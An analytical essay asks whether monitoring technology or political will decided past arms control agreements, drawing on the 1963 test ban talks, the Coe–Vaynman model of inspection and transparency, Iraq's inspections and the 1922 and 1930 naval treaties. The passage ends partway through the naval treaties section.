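# Did verification technology decide whether past arms control agreements were made?

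## What verification is, and what it would mean for it to be the constraint

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They disagreed partly over how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory each year. Moscow would accept three and Washington wanted seven, as the American and British leaders, Kennedy and Macmillan, acknowledged in a joint letter to the Soviet leader Khrushchev (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). The talks produced no such ban. Would they have succeeded if seismologists had been able to tell every underground explosion from an earthquake, or did the governments not want the treaty enough?

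The same doubt applies to many attempts to limit weapons, from the naval treaties of the 1920s to the ban on chemical weapons in the 1990s. It matters in practice again because some people now want states to make agreements on artificial intelligence. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends the 1963 episode as required study for anyone who designs such agreements. A government that hopes for a future agreement has good reason to pay for verification instruments early if poor instruments held past agreements back, but the money may achieve very little if governments themselves were the obstacle.

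### The terms

Verification is the process of judging whether a party is keeping an agreement. It consists of collecting evidence, interpreting it and deciding whether it is good enough. American analysts verified a treaty when they counted Soviet missile launchers, compared the count with the treaty's limit and advised the president whether Moscow had complied. Monitoring is only the collecting of evidence, such as photographing the launchers by satellite.

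SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides verification into stages, starting with monitoring. The data are then processed, and a computer might turn the infrared image of a missile's exhaust into figures for speed and altitude. Specialists analyse the data, and finally governments decide whether the event was a violation. They usually draw on other information too, because a single device seldom settles the matter. Better instruments help most in the early stages.

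National technical means are a state's own monitoring systems, chiefly satellites, which it uses without the other side's help. The standard example is an American satellite counting Soviet missile silos. Many treaties since the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the American–Soviet negotiations of 1969 to 1979 on long-range missiles and bombers, forbid each party to interfere with the other's national technical means. The SALT texts define minor technical terms in great detail but leave "national technical means" undefined, and SIPRI notes that neither side pressed for a definition.

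On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place on the inspected state's territory. For example, a team might drill for radioactive debris where seismometers have recorded a suspicious tremor. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) lists short-notice visits to declared bases, planned visits to watch the destruction of weapons, permanent monitoring at missile factories, and challenge inspections, which one party demands because it suspects a violation at a place where no banned item should be. The inspected state has to agree to every element of the arrangement, and inspectors see only one place at one time (Foreign Service Journal, 2009).

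A government considers verification adequate if it expects to find militarily significant cheating in time to respond. The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper on verifying the second SALT treaty, asks whether the United States could detect a covert Soviet attempt to deploy weapons in strategically significant numbers, along with smaller trends that would give warning of one. It does not require detecting every small breach. The treaty initially allowed each side 2,400 strategic missiles and bombers, so by this standard it could be verifiable even if a dozen hidden missiles might escape notice, but not if several hundred could.

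How much verification is adequate is partly a technical matter and partly a choice. In January 1963 William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told Soviet negotiators that better seismic data would lower the number of inspections his government needed. When they pressed him for specific values, he doubted that an exact relationship existed and added that political judgments of course came into play (State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*). Yet earlier in the talks an American background paper, *Brief Summary--Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, had rejected a Soviet proposal because it based the inspection quota on a purely political decision.

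The standard for verification can also change while the evidence stays the same. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all reported excellent Soviet compliance with SALT, but the Reagan administration, by SIPRI's account, emphatically rejected SALT on the same evidence. It preferred the term "effective" verification and saw military value in small margins of superiority, so small violations mattered more to it. The Foreign Service Journal later proposed three tests of whether a treaty is effectively verifiable: whether the monitoring outmatches a cheat's ability to hide, whether the treaty meets a country's needs given the other parties' record and the consequences of a breach, and whether timely remedies exist. A sharper satellite camera makes cheating harder to hide, but it doesn't change the other side's record or provide a remedy.

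### Necessary, sufficient and binding

People who say that verification held an agreement back can mean different things. They may mean that it was necessary, so governments would not have signed without it. They may mean that it was sufficient, so governments would have signed once they had it. Or they may mean that it was the binding constraint, the obstacle whose removal would have produced an agreement with everything else unchanged. People often treat evidence that verification was necessary as evidence that it was binding. This is a mistake, because an agreement that needs verification can still be blocked by something else once verification is available.

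Suppose that an agreement requires both willing governments and good enough monitoring. There are then four possible situations.

| | Monitoring good enough | Monitoring not good enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments willing** | Agreement | No agreement. Verification is the binding constraint: better monitoring alone would bring a treaty. |
| **Governments unwilling** | No agreement. Politics is the binding constraint: a change of mind alone would bring a treaty. | No agreement. Both obstacles are real, and removing either one alone changes nothing. |

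In every case in this table, an agreement requires both good monitoring and willing governments. Monitoring is the constraint only where governments are willing to sign but cannot check compliance. Where they are unwilling and also cannot check, a negotiator who says his country could never sign without better verification is telling the truth, but even a perfect instrument would not produce a treaty. An outside observer has trouble telling these two situations apart, because in both there is no agreement and experts are arguing about what their instruments can detect.

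The table simplifies in several ways. "Willing" has to mean willing to sign given enough confidence in the other side's compliance, because almost no government would sign without it. "Good enough" has to cover both what the instrument can do and what the host will accept, since access that proves compliance can also expose secrets. A formal model by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman centres on this problem. Governments also decide what counts as good enough, so a case can move from the right-hand column to the left without any new invention.

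The table also holds the treaty's terms fixed, but negotiators can drop whatever they cannot check. The treaty that the two powers did sign in 1963, for example, left out underground tests. *The Verification Issue*, a 1986 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, says the SALT treaties counted launchers because nobody could verify the number of warheads without inspections that Moscow refused. If that is right, verification decided what those treaties covered, but not necessarily whether they were made. The Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing international system of verification, is an exception even to the assumption that an agreement needs good monitoring.

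### Technology first and politics first

The technology-first position is that states cannot prudently give up weapons based on promises they cannot check, so what they agree to depends on what they can observe. The American arms control agency called verification "the critical element" of arms control. Foster's account of the test ban talks fits this view, since his government had reduced its demand for inspections as seismology improved. The mid-1980s negotiations on nuclear tests, chemical weapons and troops in Europe fit it too. SIPRI found that the most common reason for not signing those treaties, almost always given by Western states, was that they were not yet adequately verifiable. Taken at face value, such statements imply that research on monitoring widens the range of treaties governments can sign.

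The politics-first position is that governments make agreements when they want them, and then make verification fit. The SIPRI book states this position strongly, arguing that disputes about verification very often stand in for deeper disagreements about military doctrine and whether arms control is worth having, and that no amount of verification can substitute for political will. If verification had been the only concern, it says, governments in 1985 could have immediately signed a comprehensive test ban, a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons, and a freeze or reduction in land-based intercontinental and intermediate-range missiles. This claim relies on the book's own standard of adequate verification, which the American administration of the day did not share. The book also concedes to the other side that smaller and more mobile weapons, including cruise missiles, would become impossible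 for any technology to monitor.

The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Daley adopts the view, from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, that technical evidence limits the range of plausible standards and political actors choose within it. That is probably true, but it leaves open how wide the range was in any given year, and so whether better instruments would have changed the outcome.

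### Four questions for each case

Four questions help to place a case in the table.

1. Did the monitoring capability arrive shortly before the agreement, or long before it?
2. Did governments refuse terms that existing monitoring could have checked?
3. Did better monitoring alone bring agreement?
4. Did a political change alone bring it?

Timing is the easiest kind of evidence to establish, and the weakest. If a treaty follows within a year or two of the instrument that could check it, the lack of that instrument may have been what was holding the treaty up. If the instrument had already been working for fifteen years, the governments were waiting for something else. The gap should be measured from when governments had the capability and trusted it, which can be well after the first working device.

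Refusals are more informative, because they can include cases where governments could have verified an agreement but still rejected it. SALT II may be one. SIPRI judged it more than adequately verifiable, and Mayhew and colleagues attributed the American failure to ratify it to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. However, a single refusal can be misleading, since a government may reject verifiable terms in the hope of better ones.

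The direct test of the technology-first position is whether better monitoring alone brought agreement, but history offers few clean cases. The Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002 comes fairly close. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material, set out to place surplus weapons material under international inspection. They developed a system that let inspectors confirm the material's key characteristics while an information barrier kept secret data from them. The initiative then lost political momentum, and the parties never used the system for its intended purpose. Mayhew and colleagues also report that questions about authenticating the equipment were unresolved and that approaches had been worked out only for plutonium. Monitoring had become much better but may still not have been good enough, so the case does not clearly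 show that adequate monitoring failed to bring agreement.

The corresponding test for the politics-first position is whether a new leader or a thaw in relations was followed by a signature while the monitoring instruments stayed the same. Inspections complicate this test in a way that satellites do not, because a political change often brings permission for inspectors to enter, so monitoring improves at the same time as relations. If the inspectors' methods were already available and only the permission was new, the improvement counts as a political change.

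### What the answers cannot settle

These questions apply to seven cases, but the cases are not independent trials, because most are bargains between the same two governments in the same long rivalry. Several causes were also usually at work at once. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American defence research organisation CNA, names three things that hampered the test ban talks of 1958 to 1961: uncertainty about verifying compliance, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's wish to beat the other in public opinion. Nobody can rerun the talks without one of these to see whether the outcome would change.

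Governments also use verification as a pretext for refusing treaties they dislike on other grounds. The Soviet Union habitually objected that inspection was illegitimate, and the United States that it was inadequate. In SIPRI's judgment, both exaggerated real concerns to sway the public or to excuse failure. A president who wants a treaty ratified, by contrast, has reason to overstate how well his country can verify it. Public statements are therefore weaker evidence than private papers, and both are weaker evidence than what a government did when the other side gave way on the disputed point. If it raised a new objection each time, the earlier ones seem less sincere, although a new objection can be honest.

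The last difficulty is that governments sometimes pay for research on monitoring because they expect talks. The instrument then appears shortly before the treaty, which makes technology look like the cause even if the decision to negotiate produced both. This may be true of seismology, since by January 1963 the United States had new seismic stations of what its negotiators called the "Geneva type", after the city where the test ban talks were held. It is much less likely to be true of satellites. SIPRI observes that very few of the devices used for verification were developed primarily for that purpose. Most came out of military intelligence, which would have wanted them whether or not anyone was negotiating.

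## Two accounts of how monitoring affects agreement

A government's willingness to sign a treaty depends partly on how well it can monitor the other side and partly on what foreign inspectors would learn about its own forces. This makes it hard to say whether a negotiation failed for technical or political reasons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle is the access needed to prove compliance, because it can endanger the inspected state. Nancy Gallagher, who has written a history of the test ban talks, puts more weight on politics. In her account, people who disagree about whether arms control is worthwhile also disagree about how much doubt about compliance to tolerate.

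### A deal without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely let their rivals inspect them to prove that they are complying with an arms agreement. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Arming helps a state get its way in disputes, but two rivals could in principle negotiate the settlement that an arms race would lead to and keep the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state that intends to comply can prove it by allowing inspections.

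Their model has two states in a dispute, for instance over territory. The arming state could build a new weapon, and the monitoring state wants to know whether it is doing so. In each round the monitoring state either offers a settlement or takes some costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or a build-up of its own forces. If it makes an offer, the arming state decides whether to admit inspectors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to spend money on the weapon. If the spending produces a weapon in that round, the monitoring state finds out at once, because the arming state wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If it doesn't, the monitoring state may still detect the attempt before the next round.

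Without an agreement, the arming state tries to build the weapon, since a stronger state gets better offers. The monitoring state either tolerates this or acts to prevent it. An agreement avoids the resulting expense of weapons or a conflict. The monitoring state can use part of the saving to offer the other side a more generous settlement in return for not arming, and can withdraw this reward if it discovers cheating.

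Whether this works depends on what the arming state expects to gain by cheating and what it expects to lose. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement without inspectors a closed deal, and show that one is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a gain in the next round is worth now, as a fraction of the same gain today | 0.95 |
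| λ | The chance that one round of secret spending produces the weapon | 0.1 |
| k | The cost of that round of spending | 0.1 |
| τ | The chance that the monitoring state detects the spending if no weapon has appeared yet | To be worked out |
| S | What a deal saves: the value the two sides share under it, minus what they would have if it collapsed | 2, 1 or 0.4 |
| W | What the arming state could get from a conflict once it has the weapon | W − V = 6 |
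| V | What the arming state gets if the deal collapses | W − V = 6 |

The left side is what a cheat stands to lose. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the weapon appears or because the monitoring state detects an attempt before it succeeds. The cheat then loses its reward, which can be at most S, because a larger reward would leave the monitoring state worse off than no deal. The right side is what the cheat expects to gain, which is the chance of a stronger position minus the cost of trying.

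With the invented numbers in the table, the right side is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.47. If the deal saves 2, the left side is 1.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 0.47 when τ is about 0.16. A monitoring state that detects only one secret attempt in six can therefore deter cheating. If the deal saves 1, τ has to be about 0.44. If it saves 0.4, the left side reaches only 0.38 even when detection is certain, so the deal can't work unless the states change something other than monitoring, such as how much they have to lose from an arms race.

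The last example falls outside Coe and Vaynman's theory because they assume that each round is short, so that one round of cheating costs little and rarely succeeds. They use this assumption in their online appendix to prove that some level of monitoring short of perfection is always enough. If we apply the assumption here by reducing both k and λ from 0.1 to 0.02, the deal that saves only 0.4 becomes possible with τ at about 0.23. With λ at 0.1, even perfect detection leaves the cheater a one-in-ten chance of getting the weapon before anyone can react.

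The same condition explains why some weapons need closer monitoring than others. It is easier to limit a country with advanced nuclear technology to a hundred warheads than to none, because one secret bomb changes the balance of power less when the country already has a hundred. Warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar military value, because warships are large and unlikely to be confused with civilian products.

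### The cost of letting inspectors in

If the monitoring state can't see enough from outside, the arming state can raise τ by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or handing over data. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement that relies on such access an open deal. They argue that the two states would always reach one if opening up did not militarily disadvantage the arming state. The arming state would allow more access until the monitoring state was satisfied, because the deal leaves it better off.

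However, an inspector who checks that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. This is the transparency–security trade-off: access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an adversary. It gives the monitoring state a reason to break the deal itself, by attacking or arming while it has the information. It can promise not to, but the arming state has no particular reason to believe the promise. An open deal therefore has to meet a second condition in addition to deterring secret cheating:

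1 + δW₀ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V₁] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here W₀ is what the monitoring state could get from a conflict after it has had access, and V₁ is what the arming state gets without a deal if it has shut the inspectors out again. The right side is the value of everything in dispute over all future rounds, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. The left side is the sum of the value of the current round, what the monitoring state could get by exploiting its access, and what the arming state could get by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. If the left side is larger than the right, no division of what is in dispute can keep both states in the deal. The more useful the inspectors' information is in a war, the larger W₀ becomes and the harder the condition is to meet.

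The two conditions set a minimum and a maximum for openness. Suppose the monitoring state needs to detect 44 per cent of attempts, and access becomes too dangerous for the arming state once it reveals more than 60 per cent. Any level of access in between will do. If access becomes too dangerous at 30 per cent, there is no acceptable level. Coe and Vaynman's three corollaries then predict what kind of agreement to expect:

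- A closed deal, if the monitoring state's own means are good enough to deter cheating.
- An open deal, if they are not good enough but the extra access does little harm to the arming state's security.
- No deal, if the extra access would do too much harm.

How much harm monitoring does depends on the weapon and the country. To check a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive ingredient of nuclear weapons, inspectors might visit a few large reactors and enrichment plants. A ban on turning that material into bombs would be harder to check, because the work is small-scale, quick, and easy to pass off as conventional explosives testing. Inspectors might have to search many military bases. Inspections are also more dangerous for a secretive government whose army runs the relevant sites than for a country with a free press and civilian operators. Coe and Vaynman test their predictions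 on interwar navies, on satellites and SALT, on the missiles in the 1987 INF Treaty, and on Iraq.

If this account is right, better sensors can make a closed deal possible, and better inspection methods can check compliance while revealing less about everything else. An outside body could also do the inspecting and report only whether the state complies, but both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep what it learns secret.

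### Iraq, 1990–2003

A negotiation can fail even when thorough inspection is technically possible, as happened with Iraq. After the Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to check. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States did not believe Iraq had stopped, and invaded in 2003.

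A closed deal was impossible because Iraq was so good at concealment. Before the war, it had come close to building a nuclear weapon without American intelligence learning how far it had got. It then hid most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. American analysts therefore did not find the lack of direct evidence reassuring, and when they concluded in 2002 that the programmes were continuing, they relied almost entirely on presumption.

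Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors could have settled the question if Iraq had let them go everywhere. They cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion at modest cost, despite an insurgency. But the regime had fallen by then, and such access would have put Saddam at risk while he was in power. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and it reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to see them, but a visit would also reveal how his guards protected him. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security.

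There is good evidence that this was Saddam's worry. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime, and nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, reject the common explanation that he wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons.

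They conclude that Iraq would have accepted thorough inspections that did not threaten the regime, and that there would then have been no war. The second claim is less certain, because a government trying to overthrow Saddam may have wanted more than his disarmament. If so, the obstacle was political, and better inspections could not have removed it.

Senior U.S. officials also misread Iraq's refusals as a sign that it had weapons to hide, whereas in the model each side knows how dangerous inspections are for the other.

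### When the assumptions fail

Coe and Vaynman's optimism about monitoring depends on cheating being slow. That assumption is reasonable for battleships, which took years to build, but less so for weapons that a state can produce quickly in ordinary-looking buildings. They argue that perfect monitoring would support a deal even for such weapons, because the monitoring state would respond at least as quickly as it would without a deal. But as the example with a saving of 0.4 shows, a state that can cheat successfully within a single round gets a head start even if it is detected.

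They also assume that the monitoring state responds to any cheating it detects by the next round. States' record of doing so is mixed. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the Soviet Union violated both SALT II and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, yet neither agreement collapsed, and the United States went on to negotiate new treaties while the violations were still unresolved. Egel and Vaynman see this as a reason for optimism, since agreements can survive some cheating, but it is less encouraging for deterrence. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* cites a warning from David Kay, a former chief UN weapons inspector in Iraq, that leaders may ignore evidence of violations when admitting them would force difficult decisions. In the example where the deal saves 1, a state that responded to only half the attempts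 it detected would need to detect about 88 per cent of attempts instead of 44.

False alarms are another problem. In the model, monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never accuses an innocent state, as it would if it mistook an earthquake for a nuclear test. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but that a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it complied.

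Finally, haggling over the gains never prevents a deal in the model. If an offer from the monitoring state could leave both sides better off, they reach an agreement. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) argues that real governments often hold out for a better share or try to exchange arms control for concessions elsewhere. A Russian official, for example, might want to save nuclear talks as a bargaining chip over Ukraine. Verification hardly matters until both sides are open to a deal, and leaders may also resist one because they don't take the consequences of failure seriously. In Weisiger's view, it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to make the danger of nuclear war real to Cold War governments.

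### Gallagher's account

*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher 1990) found that governments agree on verification when the key players at home and abroad want the treaty and believe that workable verification will not have intolerable drawbacks. Gallagher gives two reasons why they fail to agree. The superpowers designed verification as a contest, which increased the pressure to cheat and spy, and opponents of arms control made the real difficulties worse to block it. Her 1999 book, *The Politics of Verification*, developed from her doctoral research on the test ban talks.

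In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher (2019) allows that evidence is relevant but argues that it leaves governments a range of plausible verification standards to choose from. She traces the choice to beliefs about what nuclear weapons are good for and how states behave, which seismometers and satellites cannot settle. In the first nuclear decade, for instance, the United States would not accept any limits without proof that intrusive inspections worked. In 1961, the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that adequate verification was enough for limited agreements and that national technical means could provide it.

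Coe and Vaynman's inequality can express part of this disagreement. Suppose that two American officials look at the same satellite photographs and agree that a treaty would save 2. One thinks successful cheating would be worth 6 to the Soviet Union, and so needs τ to be 0.16. The other thinks it would be worth 12, and so needs τ to be about 0.50. Both reason correctly from different beliefs about Soviet power. The model itself leaves out such disagreements because it assumes that everyone knows these values.

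It also doesn't account for people who argue in bad faith. Gallagher says that treaty opponents often make technical claims that nobody could disprove, when their real motives are political. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, likewise found that the test-limit negotiations of 1982 to 1990 showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political purposes. Better monitoring might not satisfy such opponents, since they can always think of another way the other side could cheat.

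Daley suggests that the two problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying.

### What would separate them

In response to the emphasis on domestic politics, Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks can block agreements only because access for monitoring is dangerous. If it were safe, each side would allow enough monitoring to satisfy the other's hawks, and the dispute would end. They add that even people who believe in nuclear superiority should want to get it as cheaply as possible.

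The reply answers hawks who sincerely worry about cheating, but not those who would oppose the treaty however well their government could verify it. The point about superiority is also weaker than it looks. If both sides expect to win an arms race, each will demand terms that reflect its expected victory, and no treaty can satisfy both.

The best test would be a proposed limit on a weapon that a state can monitor entirely from outside the other country, because access for inspectors could not be the obstacle. If the state's intelligence agencies privately judged their monitoring good enough and its politicians still rejected the limit as unverifiable, that would support Gallagher's account. Private records showing that a government refused inspections to protect particular secrets would support Coe and Vaynman's account, as the recordings from Iraq do.

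A change of leadership is harder to interpret. Egel and Vaynman note that Soviet leaders in the mid-1980s came to think they needed less secrecy, which contributed to their acceptance of intrusive verification. Coe and Vaynman could call this a milder trade-off, and Gallagher could call it politicians deciding they wanted a treaty. Vaynman's later work gives politics a larger part. According to New Books Network's summary of her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the uncertainty that follows a leadership transition or social unrest can itself make arms control possible.

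## The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

A state can monitor a rival's battleships almost entirely from outside the rival's territory, and the leading naval powers agreed to limit battleships twice between the world wars. In the same years they discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. This contrast supports the view that verification technology decides whether agreements are made, but the powers' handling of cruisers and the way the treaties ended fit that view less well.

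### What the treaties limited

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the first treaty in Washington in February 1922. The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) defines a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. In practice this meant battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty named the capital ships each navy could keep, initially 22 for Britain, 18 for the United States and 10 for each of the others. The three largest navies had to sink, break up or convert into target ships almost all their other capital ships, including unfinished ones.

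With a few exceptions, no signatory could start a new capital ship for ten years. Replacements after that could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and each navy had a cap on its total tonnage. The caps allowed the United States and Britain 15 ships each of the maximum size, Japan 9, and France and Italy 5 each.

The second treaty, signed in London in April 1930, extended the ban on new capital ships to the end of 1936, although France and Italy could still build some replacements. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* also required Britain to dispose of five more capital ships, the United States three and Japan one. Each could keep one of these, partly disarmed, for training. All three countries also accepted limits on their smaller warships.

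| Cap on total tonnage | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | No cap | No cap |
| Other cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | No cap | No cap |
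| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | No cap | No cap |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | No cap | No cap |

Neither treaty provided for inspections. Each government had to tell the others when it laid the keel of a new ship and report the ship's displacement and main dimensions, but the others had no right to measure it.

### Counting ships from outside

Inspectors were unnecessary because battleships were very hard to hide. Coe and Vaynman explain that shipyards typically built them in the open and took years to finish one, which gave spies and newspapers plenty of time to notice and rival navies time to respond. Their theory predicts a closed deal in this situation. Navies already collected the necessary information routinely. Munson, an American naval officer, writes that the US Office of Naval Intelligence prepared for the Washington conference by compiling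 figures on foreign naval spending, building programmes and existing warships. It also had its attachés at embassies abroad report local opinion about a possible agreement.

The British Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, was confident that it could count foreign ships. In 1921 it expected to hear before long, "from one source or another", if a country was building a battleship or a submarine. In 1932 it said inspection was clearly unnecessary for checking the number of ships and the size of their guns, since "there can be no real doubt as to the facts". This opinion suited the Admiralty, which was resisting inspection for other reasons at the time. But French and American officials also thought a country could hardly build a capital ship in secret.

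Tonnage was harder to check. A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals its own weight. The treaties used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. This was a compromise between navies with different needs, and Naval Gazing (2018), a specialist blog, remarks that no ship was ever in this condition. A foreign observer might work out a ship's length and width from a photograph, but would have to estimate how deep it would float without fuel. For a hull 200 metres long and 30 metres wide, misjudging the depth by one metre would change the estimate by roughly 4,000 tons, more than a tenth of the weight allowed for a battleship.

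Modernisation was another weak point. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* notes that navies had normally kept updating their major ships. The Washington treaty allowed them to add at most 3,000 tons to an existing ship, for protection against aircraft and submarines. Work inside an existing hull is less conspicuous than building a new ship.

The Admiralty conceded in 1932 that spies would miss small excesses in tonnage, but it considered these marginal and expected to detect large ones easily. If Japan had built nine battleships of the maximum size and made each a tenth too heavy, it would have gained 31,500 tons, slightly less than the weight of one extra battleship. The Admiralty's standard was close to what later governments called adequate verification.

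### Armies and air forces

Soldiers and military aircraft were much harder to count because many were hard to distinguish from civilians and civilian aircraft. British officials observed that they had to regard every German man of military age as a potential soldier. They also worried that conscription would let the French air force call up skilled mechanics from every trade in an emergency. Factories that made commercial aircraft could quickly switch to military ones, and a government at war might convert its airliners into bombers. Aerial photographs could help estimate how many aircraft a rival had in service but showed little about its reserves or how fast its air force could expand. The United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian aircraft industry ended and the military one began.

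Inspectors could have resolved much of this uncertainty. They had supervised disarmament inside Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies imposed after the First World War, and Coe and Vaynman report that both Britain and France thought these inspections had worked. France insisted on inspections for any wider agreement on land or air forces.

Britain thought inspection necessary for checking the German army but refused to be inspected itself. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some British stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Moretz, a naval historian, writes that at Washington Britain avoided opening its research establishments, factories and magazines to outsiders, which mattered because it was ahead in anti-submarine warfare and had improved its guns since the war. The United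 States likewise feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

These fears are good evidence for the transparency–security trade-off, although not all of them were about what an adversary might learn. Britain worried partly about losing the confidence of France, a friendly country it had promised to defend against German attack in the Locarno treaty of 1925. Inspections meant to detect excess weapons would have shown that Britain had too few, and in 1933 a British cabinet committee discussed how this would make the promise look worthless.

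France's fears for its security were also an obstacle to limits on armies. Moretz notes that Russia and Germany, whose latent power France feared, were absent from the Washington conference, and that France would not consider reducing its army without a collective guarantee of its defence. If France had kept to that condition, even perfect monitoring would not have produced a treaty on armies. Verification and French security therefore both seem to have been real obstacles in the land talks, and removing only one would probably have changed little.

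What a state can verify depends partly on how much else it is willing to restrict. Governments could in theory have made mechanised armies easier to monitor by limiting civilian industry too. Coe and Vaynman mention a ban on making any mechanised vehicles, which would have removed the need to tell military ones from civilian ones. But governments would also have had to give up cars, lorries and tractors, and probably none would have done that for the sake of disarmament.

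### Why the powers wanted a naval deal

Good monitoring made the naval treaties possible, but it doesn't explain why the first one came in 1922. Battleships were about as easy to count before the First World War, when Britain and Germany competed to build them and failed to agree on limits. This suggests that something else needed for an agreement was missing before the war.

Money was one reason for the 1922 treaty, which saved all five powers the cost of a new building race. The First World War had left Britain economically weak, and Gamble (1993) notes in *Decline of the Dreadnought* that scholars emphasise this when explaining why Britain accepted limits on capital ships. The treaty also gave the United States equality with the Royal Navy, which Britain had previously tried to keep ahead of all rivals.

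The other part was a political settlement in the Pacific. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), a contemporary account reproduced by Teaching American History, describes the American aim as improving policies in the Far East to make war in the Pacific less likely and so permit a general limitation of armaments. In the resulting bargain, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, Britain and Japan gave up their alliance, which had made the Americans suspicious, in return for a four-power pact, and nine governments signed a treaty on China. Agreeing on the naval balance was much harder. Britain and Japan welcomed a pause in battleship building but balked at the ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

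The naval treaty also froze fortifications and bases on many Pacific islands. This probably made it easier for Japan to accept its lower limit, because a distant fleet is less threatening without nearby bases to refuel and repair. The freeze was harder to check than the number of battleships, since guns on a remote island are less visible than a ship under construction. The powers also promised not to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, apart from strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. Governments were evidently willing to include some terms they could not monitor well when they wanted the agreement as a whole.

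Cruisers and submarines were the opposite case, because governments could have monitored a limit on them but rejected it. The Admiralty thought it would soon hear about any new submarine, and cruisers were larger still. Yet the Washington treaty did not cap the total tonnage of either. According to Moretz, Britain wanted more cruisers than the United States would offer, and failed to get submarines abolished or severely restricted. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to cap the tonnage of both. There is no sign that cruisers had become easier to count since 1922, but the terms had changed, and Britain now got a larger allowance of light cruisers than the United States. France and Italy did not accept these caps, although their cruisers were no less visible.

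The naval powers seem to have limited battleships first because they could count them and had reasons to want fewer. They left armies and aircraft out of the agreement partly because these were hard to monitor. Among the ships everyone could count, the powers chose which to limit, and when, according to their national interests.

### Cheating and the end of the limits

Navies cheated on tonnage, where monitoring was weakest. Japan's Mogami-class cruisers were probably the worst violators, according to Naval Gazing. By the mid-1930s six countries were designing or building new battleships, but only Britain, France and the United States felt bound by the limits, according to Navy General Board, a naval history site. The other three were Italy, Japan and Germany. Germany had not signed either treaty, but in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935 it promised to keep its fleet to 35 per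 cent of Britain's.

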